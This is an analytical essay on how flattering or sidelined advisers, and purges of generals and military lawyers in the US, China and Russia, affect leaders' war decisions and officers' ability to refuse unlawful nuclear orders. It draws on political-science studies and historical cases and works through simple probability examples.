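Repression makes the choice worse over time. A ruler who kills a defeated rival faces fewer challengers for a while, but whoever eventually wins will have good reason to kill that ruler in turn. The ruler now has more to lose, so appoints safer and less able people, which makes serious mistakes more likely. In the model, this happens even if the ruler's circle doesn't shrink. A council helps somewhat, because members who would have to coordinate a betrayal are less likely to attempt one, so the ruler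 can risk appointing abler people. But the more the ruler has to lose, the less able the council's members will still be.

The model applies only weakly to democracies, because an American president who loses office doesn't expect to be killed. It also explains why advisers might know too little, rather than why they flatter. The two problems probably occur together, though, because an adviser who was chosen only because the leader trusts them has no professional reputation to rely on after an argument.

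### Five advisers and a president who is wrong

Even able advisers are of little use if they keep their doubts to themselves. Suppose that the president in the North Korean example believes a strike would destroy every missile, and is wrong. Five advisers have studied the question separately, and each has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. If all of them say what they think, the chance that at least three tell the president about the mistake is

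10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94%

If advisers who disagree with the president pretend to agree three times in four, each one's chance of objecting falls from 80% to 20%, even though they know as much as before. The chance that a majority objects falls to about 6%, and the chance that nobody objects is 33%.

A president who realised this could partly correct for it by giving objections more weight than agreement. An adviser objects 20% of the time if the president is wrong, but only 5% of the time if the president is right, because the adviser must then both make a mistake and admit to disagreeing. An objection is therefore four times as likely if the president is wrong. Agreement is almost worthless as evidence, because an adviser agrees 80% of the time if the president is wrong and 95% of the time if the president is right.

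The table shows what a president who started out thinking there was a 50% chance of being wrong should conclude.

| Advisers who object | Chance the president is wrong, if advisers are honest | Chance the president is wrong, if they hide three objections in four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 30% |
| One | 1.5% | 67% |
| Two | 20% | 91% |
| Three | 80% | 98% |

A president who allows for advisers' reluctance to disagree should conclude that a lone objector is probably right, even when the other four advisers agree with the president. Taking all five at their word would instead leave the president almost certain of being right.

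When advisers are more afraid, they object less often, but their objections are just as credible. If advisers hid 19 objections out of 20, an objection would still be four times as likely when the president was wrong as when the president was right, but the chance of hearing any would fall from 67% to 18%. This assumes that advisers are equally timid whether they are right or wrong. An objection should count for more if people with strong evidence are more willing to speak up, and for less if it comes from an adviser who objects to everything.

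The example also assumes that the advisers' mistakes are independent. If they aren't, five honest advisers may be no better than one. For instance, if all five rely on the same intelligence report and it is wrong, they will all be wrong.

In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, doubts that leaders correct for their officials' fear. In theory, a leader who knows that officials are frightened could discount everything they report and be no worse off than someone deciding alone. But people enjoy good news, he says, and are too ready to believe evidence that confirms their views. He also suggests that leaders who rose by winning one gamble after another may trust their instincts over the data.

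### Informed officials can hurt a leader

Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (2023) distinguishes three ways leaders organise their governments. In integrated institutions, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officials all have access to the leader and share information with one another. In siloed institutions, they report to the leader separately, so nobody checks anyone else's claims. In fragmented institutions, the leader mostly decides without these officials.

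The integrated arrangement should produce the best information, because a foreign ministry that sees the army's estimates can challenge them. But well-informed officials can also leak, oppose the leader in public or, in some countries, help stage a coup. Jost argues that leaders who fear their officials therefore weaken the institutions that would inform them best. These leaders tend to keep officials in silos, where they remain useful, when there are serious threats abroad, but may cut them out altogether when the main concerns are at home.

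Officials notice when a leader stops consulting them, and become more careful. In the interview, Jost says they try to find out what the boss thinks and then look for evidence to support it. If they can't do either, they write something so bland that it will be safe whatever happens. Fragmented institutions therefore reduce both the amount and the quality of the information that reaches the leader.

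To test the theory, Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Countries with integrated institutions were more likely to achieve their goals in international crises, according to *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), a review of Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War*. By Jost's count, countries have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the crises they started since the Second World War. An earlier version of the data, described in *Decision by Design* (Jost 2018), covered 1946 to 2012 and included 857 decision-making and coordinating bodies and 5,339 leaders, ministers and intelligence advisers.

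Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. The arrangements therefore depend on more than leaders' personalities and the institutions they inherited.

The statistics can't fully separate the effect of the institutions from the effect of leaders' reasons for choosing them. A frightened leader might both shut out officials and start reckless fights, and better meetings would not have prevented those fights. Jost tries to address this by examining whether officials in particular crises had information that could have changed the leader's mind.

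Two of Jost's cases involve India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. In 1999, a year after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved an incursion into Indian-held territory at Kargil. According to Mastro's summary, Sharif had no good way to evaluate what the army told him because Pakistan's institutions were siloed. India had created a National Security Council by the time of its next major crisis with Pakistan, in 2001 and 2002, and Jost argues that the council's information helped prevent mistakes.

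### Mao in 1962 and 1969

Jost's most useful comparison is between two decisions by Mao Zedong. In the spring of 1962, four years into the famine and economic collapse of the Great Leap Forward, Mao learned from Chinese intelligence that Chiang Kai-shek was preparing to invade the mainland from Taiwan. Mao took the threat seriously and said so early, which might have discouraged disagreement. But he also called meetings of the Politburo, the Central Military Commission and a smaller foreign-policy group, with diplomats as well as officers present, and Jost finds that the discussion was fairly candid.

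The foreign ministry suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. If so, Washington could restrain him, because a treaty gave the United States an effective veto over a major attack. China mobilised troops openly to show its readiness, and asked about American intentions through the American ambassador in Warsaw. President Kennedy approved the reply, which made clear that the United States was not behind an invasion. Wang Bingnan, China's representative in Warsaw, cabled it to Beijing, where it went to Mao and to senior members of the Politburo, the foreign ministry, the military commission and the intelligence agency. Wang later wrote that it had a large effect on Mao's thinking. Mao had used force over Taiwan in the 1950s, but this time he held back.

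By 1969 Mao had destroyed most of that system. He worried that the party would lose its revolutionary spirit after his death, and in late 1962 he began to attack senior officials and make decisions in smaller groups. The Cultural Revolution then purged the foreign-policy bureaucracy. The officials who remained could safely express a much narrower range of opinions.

By the late 1960s, China and the Soviet Union were enemies with a disputed border, and both had nuclear weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, Mao feared that China might be next. He decided that a sharp blow would make Moscow back down. According to a study published by CNA, an American research organisation, Chinese troops ambushed and killed a group of Soviet border guards on 2 March 1969 on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River.

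The Soviets escalated instead, fighting back along the river, opening a second front on China's western border by August and making veiled nuclear threats by the autumn. Historians disagree about how serious those threats were, but China's leaders took them seriously. Jost found no sign in the available Soviet records that Moscow had been planning an attack before March, so if he is right, Mao brought on the danger he was trying to prevent.

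Mao led China in both cases, so his personality can't explain the whole difference. But other things had changed too. In 1962 China was too weak to welcome a war, and Washington was willing to reassure it. In 1969 diplomats may have had no equally clear answer to bring back, because Soviet intentions really were uncertain. Better institutions would probably have warned Mao that the Soviets might escalate, but he might not have listened.

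### What is missing when a department is left out

Leaders can also get a distorted picture from honest advisers if they hear from too few kinds of adviser. Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, analysed 5,400 texts from high-level American deliberations during Cold War crises. He used close reading and automated methods to measure what advisers talked about, how uncertain they sounded and how aggressive a policy they recommended.

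State Department officials talked much more than others about an adversary's politics, such as its unity at home and its willingness to keep fighting. They also expressed more uncertainty. Schub's further analysis suggests that they did so because of the subject, not because diplomats are cautious by temperament. Officials can use photographs from satellites and spy planes to count missiles, but not to tell how much punishment a government will accept.

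A leader who excludes the diplomats therefore hears less about how the enemy will react, and the remaining advice sounds more certain than it should. Schub sees this in President George W. Bush's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Bush had limited advice from the departments best able to judge Iraqi politics, and reportedly asked "why aren't they cheering?" as he watched coalition forces arrive in Basra.

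A nuclear decision conference may have the same gap, because General Milley's list of its main participants includes no diplomat. In the North Korean example, defence officials could tell the president how many missiles a strike might destroy. But it is a political question whether Kim Jong Un would fire the surviving missiles at Seoul or Los Angeles, and the official whose department knows most about that might not be on the call.

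Schub found that diplomats were as likely as defence officials to support more aggressive policies. One possible reason is that presidents choose people who already agree with them for both departments. Candid advice makes decisions better informed but not always more cautious, because a candid adviser may argue for a strike.

### Dictators, and Putin before 2022

Dictatorships vary widely in how much officials can restrain the leader. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of authoritarian government start military conflicts. Civilian regimes in which other elites could punish the leader were no more likely than democracies to start one, while military juntas and regimes dominated by one person were more likely to.

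Weeks's explanation depends partly on what happens after a war goes badly. A leader whom the party can remove has more reason to avoid a foolish war than a personalist leader, who may stay in power after one. Jost's theory concerns what the leader knows beforehand. The two effects often reinforce each other, since a ruler who has made it impossible for officials to punish him has usually also made it dangerous for them to disagree. But an accountable leader may still be badly informed, and Mastro thinks the most important result in Jost's data is that institutional design predicts crisis decisions better than regime type does.

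Vladimir Putin, who ordered the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, is the best-known recent example of a personalist leader who seems to have been badly advised. Egorov and Sonin report that he relied increasingly on old personal connections instead of professional officials, and gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. They write that before the invasion he ignored, in public and in private, military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support his decision.

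A televised meeting of Russia's Security Council, three days before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, gave outsiders a rare view of how officials behaved in front of Putin. He asked them one by one whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported making the regions part of Russia, which Putin had not asked about. He seemed to be guessing at the answer Putin wanted. But Putin staged the meeting for television, so it is weak evidence of what officials told him in private.

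Egorov and Sonin call the evidence anecdotal, and it supports two explanations. Either officials told Putin that Ukraine would collapse because they thought he wanted to hear it, or some of them warned him and he ignored them. Better advice might have prevented the invasion in the first case but not in the second. The wrong forecast doesn't prove flattery either, because many Western officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days.

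The case fits Egorov and Sonin's model only loosely. They present it as a theory of how authoritarian governments decline, not of why wars start. Their other examples, such as Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's of Kuwait, are all famous disasters, so a fair test would also need to include long-serving dictators who received bad advice and did nothing reckless. They also cite broader evidence that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their rule. If this pattern extends to decisions about war, a nuclear-armed dictatorship may become more dangerous the longer its ruler stays in power.

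### Leaders who don't want to know

Elected leaders also shut out officials who might embarrass them. According to Jost's chapter *The United States during the Early Cold War* (2024), President Lyndon Johnson feared that leaks from the bureaucracy would derail his civil rights and welfare laws, so he moved the important discussions of Vietnam from the National Security Council to a small Tuesday lunch. Johnson later said that council meetings leaked "like a sieve" but the lunches never did.

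The lunches kept discussions secret, but they also excluded people who doubted that escalation would work. Jost names George Ball and Allen Whiting at the State Department and Chester Cooper on the council's staff, who were all worried in 1964. Jost argues that Ball had little influence by the spring of 1965, when he is popularly thought to have had a proper hearing, and that he had tried to tell Johnson much more the previous year. Johnson escalated the war on the advice of a few people, and the escalation helped end his presidency.

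Johnson's choice was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, because he had good reason to fear leaks and the laws he was protecting were among the most important of the century. His critics inside the government did not risk prison or execution, and some of them spoke up, but Johnson could avoid hearing their objections just by leaving them out of meetings.

Mastro objects that Jost may expect too much of officials. He assumes they have good information that leaders fail to use, but officials are often uncertain too and interpret the same evidence differently. Leaders can also misjudge accurate intelligence because it conflicts with their existing beliefs. She cites research by Keren Yarhi-Milo showing that leaders give extra weight to vivid personal impressions, such as those from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the military capabilities they are trained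 to measure. If a president has met Kim Jong Un and thinks he would back down, even a frank report to the contrary may not change the president's mind.

Deng Xiaoping had plenty of warning before China invaded Vietnam in 1979, but most of the good information reached him informally, because people were afraid to speak frankly in official meetings. He wanted a short war to "teach a lesson" to Vietnam, which had invaded Cambodia and moved closer to Moscow. When Deng visited the United States that January, President Jimmy Carter advised him against the war, both in a small group and alone, and suggested moving troops to the border instead. Around then, Deng also learned how badly the Cultural Revolution had damaged his army.

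Deng invaded anyway. The army took its objectives, but so slowly and with such heavy losses that the Vietnamese concluded they had taught China the lesson. Jost thinks the warnings came too late, because Deng had already committed himself politically and would have found it hard to back down. Advisers on a nuclear decision conference could face the same difficulty. If the president has called the war room to order a strike, rather than to ask whether one would work, even advisers who object frankly have to talk the president out of a decision already made.

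## What happens to refusal when top officials are loyalists or the leader is cut off?

If advisers don't talk a president out of a strike, stopping it depends on officers who are willing to refuse. But a leader who rewards agreement in advisers will probably also want it from generals and government lawyers. Refusal can stop an unlawful order only if three conditions hold: someone willing to refuse holds one of the few posts where refusing would work, that person has a legal ground for refusing, and they know enough to see that the order is wrong. Suppose each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three would then hold 51% of the time. If appointing loyalists cut each figure to 40%, all three would hold only 6% of the time.

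### Who holds the posts

Very few Americans could do much to stop a launch order. They include the defence secretary, the head of Strategic Command, the war room's staff and, less directly, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and his lawyer. The president nominates the most senior of them, and the defence secretary can reassign most of the others.

President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have removed an unusual number of senior officers since early 2025. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) lists about twenty departures. The table shows those closest to nuclear decisions or to the legal advice and intelligence behind them.

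| Who left | When | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | February 2025 | Hegseth called him "not the right man for the moment" |
| Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, top lawyers of the Army and Air Force | February 2025 | Hegseth said he did not want "roadblocks" to presidential orders |
| Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | August 2025 | Reportedly a loss of confidence |
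| Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, chief planner on the Joint Staff | Autumn 2025 | Reported clashes with Hegseth |
| Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the chairman's legal adviser | Announced July 2026 | Personal reasons |
| Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, McGee's successor | October 2026 | Accusations of leaking, or a lack of confidence |

Some of these departures may have nothing to do with loyalty. Widmar told ProPublica that his job had kept him apart from his wife for two years (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). The accusation against Sylvia would justify dismissing anyone if true (Stewart, 2026, *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*). Nobody on Cook's list ran Strategic Command or the war room. General Randy George, the Army chief of staff forced out during the war with Iran, had no role in launching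 nuclear weapons (ABC News, 2026, *Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George*).

The administration argues that the armed forces had too many generals and that an elected government may choose its own. Hegseth called cutting the number of generals and admirals by about a fifth "long overdue". CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"* reports that he said in September 2026 that the cut had largely happened, while Cook describes it as a plan for the start of 2027. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, agrees that an administration has a right to leaders who will carry out its policies, as long as the policies are legal.

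A cut of that size does not necessarily make refusal less likely. Suppose that 30 out of 100 generals would refuse an unlawful nuclear order, and that the Pentagon removes 20 of the 100. If all 20 would have refused, the share of refusers among the remaining generals falls to 12.5%. If none would have refused, it rises to 37.5%. If the cuts had nothing to do with willingness to refuse, it stays at about 30%.

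Choosing somebody for a particular post can have a larger effect. If a leader's loyalty test is right 80% of the time, a candidate who passes it has about a 10% chance of being a refuser, down from 30%. After two independent tests, the chance is under 3%. But the test has to predict refusal. *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits* (Bertrand, CNN, 2025) cites two sources who say that Hegseth's staff asked candidates for the top military legal posts about Covid vaccines and transgender troops. The answers reveal a candidate's politics, but may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a nuclear strike order. If the answers predicted refusal correctly only 55% of the time, a candidate who passed would still have a 26% chance of being a refuser.

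The dismissals also affect officers who keep their jobs. Two military lawyers told CNN that they had become nervous about giving independent opinions, and another said that no lawyer was "trying to rock the boat". An officer who needs colleagues at other command posts to join a refusal will find it harder to persuade them if they have seen people fired for much less than refusing an order.

### Lawyers who approve what the president wants

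Hegseth said in February 2025 that he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and don't try to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports that the Navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks before Berger and Plummer were dismissed, so all three services were left without a permanent top lawyer. Some accounts count three dismissals. Hegseth also lowered the rank of the posts from three stars to two.

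The lower rank may make military lawyers less likely to be heard. After 2001, several warned that the government's treatment of detainees was torture, but as two-star officers they were often too junior to attend the relevant meetings. Senator Lindsey Graham, a former Air Force lawyer, successfully pushed for a third star so that commanders would hear them. A former defence official told CNN that a two-star general at a high-level meeting sits against the wall, not at the table.

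These lawyers do not normally take part in a nuclear decision conference. The lawyers who matter there are the chairman's legal adviser, the defence secretary's general counsel and those at Strategic Command. The administration has also moved many junior lawyers to other work. Roughly 600 serve as immigration judges and prosecutors (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*), but few of them would ever have seen a nuclear war plan.

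Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who once ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, thinks legal review would fail at the top. In Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, published in March 2026, he writes that most international lawyers would regard most or all nuclear strikes in the Iran war as illegal. But he expects the government's lawyers to approve one anyway, because they approved the strikes on suspected drug boats that began in 2025. The legal case for those strikes rested on Trump's claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which the Office of Legal Counsel accepted without question.

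According to Bertrand's sources, specialists in the Pentagon's legal office had doubts about the boat strikes, and colleagues left its top international lawyer out of the discussions. The Pentagon "categorically" denied that any lawyer with knowledge of the operations had raised concerns, and said its lawyers had advised beforehand that the strikes were permissible. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, because the sources are anonymous and the Justice Department has not published its opinion. Both sides agree that the strikes went ahead with official legal approval.

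A court is much less likely to blame an officer for believing a strike was lawful if the Justice Department had said so. The officer in the earlier example faced a 40% risk of punishment for refusing and a 10% risk for obeying, so the expected penalties would be equal if the penalty for obeying were four times as heavy as the penalty for refusing. If the Justice Department's approval cut the risk from obeying to 1%, the penalty for obeying would have to be 40 times as heavy.

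A legal opinion doesn't make an unlawful order lawful, and General Kehler told the Senate in 2017 that he would have had to judge for himself, whatever the White House lawyers said. Career officers serve longer than presidents, which also gives them a selfish reason to object. A Navy lawyer told CNN that it was wise not to stray far from the law, because a new administration would one day look for evidence of who had broken it. That reason would be weaker in a nuclear crisis, when officers might not expect a normal change of government.

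Goldsmith sees insubordination without any legal excuse as another possible check. He writes that anyone between the president and the launch crews could refuse to do their part and risk dismissal or a court-martial. This makes resistance sound easier than it is, because one missile officer who refused would not stop the launch, and the president could go around a war room that refused. But the point is useful for senior officers, who may spend too long looking for a legal ground for refusing that government lawyers have already taken away.

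### When the facts are wrong too

An honest officer may pass on an unlawful order because someone has made it look lawful, for example by claiming that North Korea is about to attack.

Suppose there is a 10% chance in a crisis that North Korea is about to attack, and that honest intelligence agencies would report an imminent attack 90% of the time when one was coming and 5% of the time when none was. An officer who hears such a report should put the chance of an attack at 67%. Now suppose analysts know the president wants a reason to strike, and report an imminent attack half the time when none is coming. The same report should raise the chance to only 17%. An officer who doesn't know how far the analysts have slanted their work will still put it at 67%.

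This kind of distortion is hard to guard against because it can happen even when no one in the war room is a loyalist. The backup command posts don't help, since they would rely on the same report.

Kruse's dismissal is the most worrying case here. In June 2025 his agency's leaked preliminary assessment found that American bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme by months, while Trump said it had obliterated the main sites. Kruse lost his post two months later. The timing doesn't prove that the assessment was the reason, but analysts who assess the next strike may well think it was.

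The 2026 war with Iran shows that official accounts can conflict even when nobody hides the facts. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. Trump gave Iran's nuclear programme as a main reason, but the Arms Control Association points out that his officials gave other reasons. Hegseth suggested that Iran was planning pre-emptive strikes and building missiles and drones to shield a future nuclear programme. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was going to attack anyway, and that Iran would then have hit American forces. On Rubio's account, Iran would have been responding to an Israeli attack. An officer deciding whether the war was self-defence would have reached a different answer depending on which official was speaking.

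### The threats against Iran

In early April 2026 Trump threatened to destroy every power station in Iran, "probably simultaneously", along with its bridges, unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz by 8pm on 7 April. That day he wrote that a "whole civilization will die tonight". Many people wondered whether he meant nuclear weapons, particularly after Vice President JD Vance said that American forces had tools they had not yet decided to use. Middle East Eye's *White House denies it is considering using nuclear weapons in Iran* reports that the White House denied he meant this and called people who thought so "absolute buffoons". The Peninsula describes an answer in which Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, seemed less certain.

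Trump agreed to a ceasefire within hours. On 23 April he ruled out a nuclear strike on Iran, saying "A nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody" (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*). His reason, according to Channels TV, was that conventional weapons had already "decimated" the Iranians. This is reassuring about that month, but the same reason might not hold in a war that was going badly.

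Borger's Guardian report *Trump Threats Cause Dilemma for US Officers*, published just before the deadline, describes the position of officers who would have had to carry out the threats. Two former military lawyers, Margaret Donovan and Rachel VanLandingham, wrote that the threatened attacks would be the most serious war crimes and went against decades of legal training. But an officer who refused could face a court-martial, and Hegseth had dismissed the lawyers who might have helped. Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026) reports that VanLandingham also doubted prosecutors would pursue individuals who obeyed.

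A power station can be a lawful target in some circumstances. According to an analysis in Just Security, the Pentagon's own manual says planners should count the patients who would soon die if a hospital lost electricity. A pilot ordered to bomb a single station might reasonably assume that somebody had counted them. The crime would be much clearer to someone who could see the orders for all the stations, but only a few senior people and their staffs would see them. The same could happen with a nuclear plan that divides many targets among crews.

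When Borger asked Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist, how confident he was that someone in the chain of command would intervene to stop Trump, Lewis answered "None", because Trump had "consistently purged the military" of people who might resist him. Mark Hertling, a retired general, offers a partial counterargument by insisting that commanders have a duty to reject illegal orders. IBTimes UK's *Retired US General Says US Military Leaders Are Duty-Bound* reports his warning alongside the removal of more than two dozen senior officers. Charli Carpenter, whose lab surveyed American troops in 2025, told Borger that soldiers have refused or quietly evaded criminal orders many times.

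Lewis is probably too pessimistic. The dismissed officers' replacements spent decades in the same institutions and learned the same law, and most dismissals did not affect the colonels who would take a president's call. But Carpenter's examples mostly involve soldiers who could see their victims, and a nuclear order would leave much less time for one refusal to encourage another. The events of April cannot settle the disagreement, because Trump is not known to have given the order.

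One rumour from that month would settle the question if it were true. Larry Johnson, a former CIA officer, said on a podcast that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes at a White House meeting and that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had stopped him. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nobody has corroborated this and that the White House called it false. The story also fits badly with the procedure, because the chairman has no codes to withhold, though he could argue with the president or warn the war room. The rumour could do harm if lower-ranking officers came to believe that the chairman would always step in and that they didn't need to.

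Paul Slovic and Rose McDermott study how people make decisions about violence. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (May 2026), they argued that the war should alert military and civilian leaders to a greater nuclear risk from the president. Goldsmith likewise asked Congress to question the White House about extreme scenarios. Congress has an advantage here because the president can't dismiss its members.

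### Purges in China

Xi Jinping has removed far more of his nuclear commanders than Trump has. In July 2023 he replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force with officers from the navy and air force. The party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, in October 2025, along with He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. Of the seven commission members appointed in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the head of its anti-corruption body, then remained.

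The official reason for most of these removals was corruption, and there is no reason to think all the charges were invented. Missile forces buy expensive equipment in secret, which makes theft easy. But the army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the system that puts the chairman in charge of the armed forces, which is a charge of disloyalty.

Whether the commission would vote on nuclear use is uncertain. If it would, and each member other than Xi had an independent 10% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection fell from 47% to 10% when the number of those members dropped from six to one. Even 10% may be too high, because the remaining member would know what had happened to the other five. If the commission wouldn't vote, Xi has still lost the people most likely to have told him privately that a strike was a mistake.

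In the Rocket Force the effect is less clear. A commander brought in from the navy owes his post to Xi and has few friends among his new subordinates, so he would find it hard to organise a refusal. He also knows less about the missiles, and might miss a technical reason to doubt a warning or a plan. But a launch still requires launch units and warhead storage crews to act, and Xi can't know thousands of them personally. Frequent purges may make these officers more afraid to disobey, or less sure whose orders will continue to count.

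### Russia and the president's appointees

Russia may require the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff or both to join in a nuclear order, but the president appoints them. In May 2024 Vladimir Putin made Andrei Belousov defence minister. Belousov was an economist with no military career and no following in the army that might protect him if he refused an order. Valery Gerasimov had by then led the General Staff for more than eleven years and had kept his post through the badly planned invasion of Ukraine. These facts do not prove that either man would agree to anything Putin ordered.

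If both men must confirm an order and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the order has a 19% chance of failing. If Putin chooses loyalists who each have a 1% chance of refusing, that drops to 2%, even though the formal rule is unchanged.

Putin would need many more people to use a shorter-range nuclear weapon than a long-range one, because its warhead would have to come out of storage first. In October 2022, when Western governments feared Russia might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, an article in The Japan Times argued that disobedience was a realistic possibility because dozens of officers would have to approve and relay the order.

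A leader can't fill dozens of posts with personal friends. If 30 officers all have to cooperate and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 79% chance that at least one refuses. But preparations that take days also leave time to replace people. If a commander could replace each refuser once, with someone equally likely to refuse, the chance that the order fails would drop to 7%. Requiring many officers to cooperate therefore helps stop an order only if refusers are hard to replace or the delay gives others time to act.

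### Leaders who doubt that anyone will obey

A leader may also decide not to give an order because someone might refuse it. A refused nuclear order would show everyone that the leader had lost control of the armed forces, which could be fatal in a personalist regime.

Let G be what the leader expects to gain if the order succeeds, L what the leader would lose if subordinates refused it, and f the chance of refusal. Giving the order is worthwhile for the leader only if

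(1 − f)G > fL, or f < G / (G + L)

If a refusal would hurt the leader nine times as much as a successful strike would help, a 10% chance of refusal is enough to prevent the order. So subordinates who would probably obey could still restrain a leader who isn't sure they will.

This calculation depends on the leader's estimate of f, which sycophancy also distorts. Officials who tell a leader that the army will win will also say that it will obey. The leader might then give an order that officers would refuse. That is better than a launch but still very dangerous, because other countries could see preparations for a strike and attack first. The restraint is also weak when a leader is about to lose power anyway, because L is then small and ordering a strike could look worth trying even if officers may well refuse.

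A leader can learn more about f before risking a nuclear order by giving less extreme orders of doubtful legality and seeing who objects. Trump may have learned something of this kind from the boat strikes, whether or not he intended them as a test. Admiral Alvin Holsey, whose command carried out the strikes, announced his early departure within weeks of their start, but they continued.

There is little direct evidence that fear of refusal has ever stopped a nuclear strike, and such evidence would be hard to find because the leader would give no order. Putin had some reason to doubt his officers after June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow and most of the army did little to stop it. Xi has reasons for doubt too, as American intelligence reportedly found in 2023 that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel,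 though some specialists doubt the story. If the story is true, Xi can't be certain that his missiles would work, let alone that their crews would fire them.

The Japan Times column also discussed whether Western governments should try to sway Russian officers in advance. A public warning that officers would be held responsible for a nuclear strike might raise both the chance that they would refuse and Putin's estimate of that chance. But open contact with particular officers would probably get them replaced by people Putin trusts more.

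### A president who calls alone

A president can choose to be isolated, because the law lets a president call the war room without consulting anyone. Borger notes that who joined the conference call would depend on who was available at short notice. Very few people might be available at three in the morning with no warning of an attack.

A president who calls alone avoids advisers who could object, but also makes the order look strange. A colonel who hears only the president, with no crisis under way, has an obvious reason to ask where everyone else is. The colonel would have less reason to hesitate if a loyal defence secretary and a compliant lawyer joined the call and agreed. In Milgram's experiments, most people stopped when two authorities disagreed, but loyalists would not disagree with the president. A conference with them could therefore be worse than no conference. The value of the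 procedures that General Milley reminded his officers to follow in 2021 depends on who joins the call.

Subordinates can also isolate a leader without meaning to. Harry Truman knew nothing about the atomic bomb project until he became president in April 1945. Knight-Boyle describes the memorandum by General Groves that Truman read at his first full briefing. Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb, and wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Truman could have said no, but nobody at the briefing presented that as an option.

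A vice president who took over during a nuclear crisis might be in the same position, but with minutes instead of months. Brent Scowcroft, who advised two presidents on national security, said in 1981 that apart from the secretaries of state and defence, the potential successors were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command. Such a successor would depend on whoever briefed them.

### Commanders who lose contact

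Isolation can also leave commanders with weapons and no leader to ask. Governments have dealt with this by giving commanders permission in advance, known as pre-delegation, mainly so that an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied American nuclear planning for the government before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, considered this aim legitimate. But he found it paradoxical that the government kept the permissions secret, because they could deter an attack on Washington only if the Soviets knew about them.

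In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy of letting some commanders use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and he issued secret instructions for it the following year. He was closely involved in drafting the rules because he wanted to avoid reckless or accidental use. But the permissions may have spread further than he expected. According to Ellsberg, Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. Felt had given similar permission to commanders below him, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii.

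Suppose that 20 such commanders each lost contact for one hour a day, at random times. At any moment, there would be a 57% chance that at least one was out of touch. Losing contact alone did not permit a launch, because the other circumstances also had to apply. But a commander who lost contact had to judge those circumstances without the people who knew most about them.

The danger is greatest in a crisis. If contact fails for one hour in 24 for ordinary reasons, and would certainly fail after an attack on Washington, silence is weak evidence of an attack. In peacetime, when the chance that an attack has just happened might be 1 in 100,000, silence raises it to about 1 in 4,000. In a crisis where that chance is already 1%, silence raises it to about 20%, so a commander who assumed an attack had happened would be wrong four times out of five.

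John F. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, even during the Cuban missile crisis, and Lyndon Johnson approved a very similar version in 1964. From 1965 the North American air defence command also had authority to use nuclear weapons under severe restrictions. A separate plan, Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack on the United States left the president dead or missing. It applied even if the attack was conventional and only one of the two countries, or neither, was responsible. Johnson changed the plan in October 1968 so that commanders would make a limited response against the country responsible.

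Furtherance shows how pre-delegation can make refusal harder. An officer who doubted the order could not have asked the president whether he really wanted to destroy China for something Moscow had done. The officer would have had only a duty to follow a document written for a situation nobody had fully foreseen.

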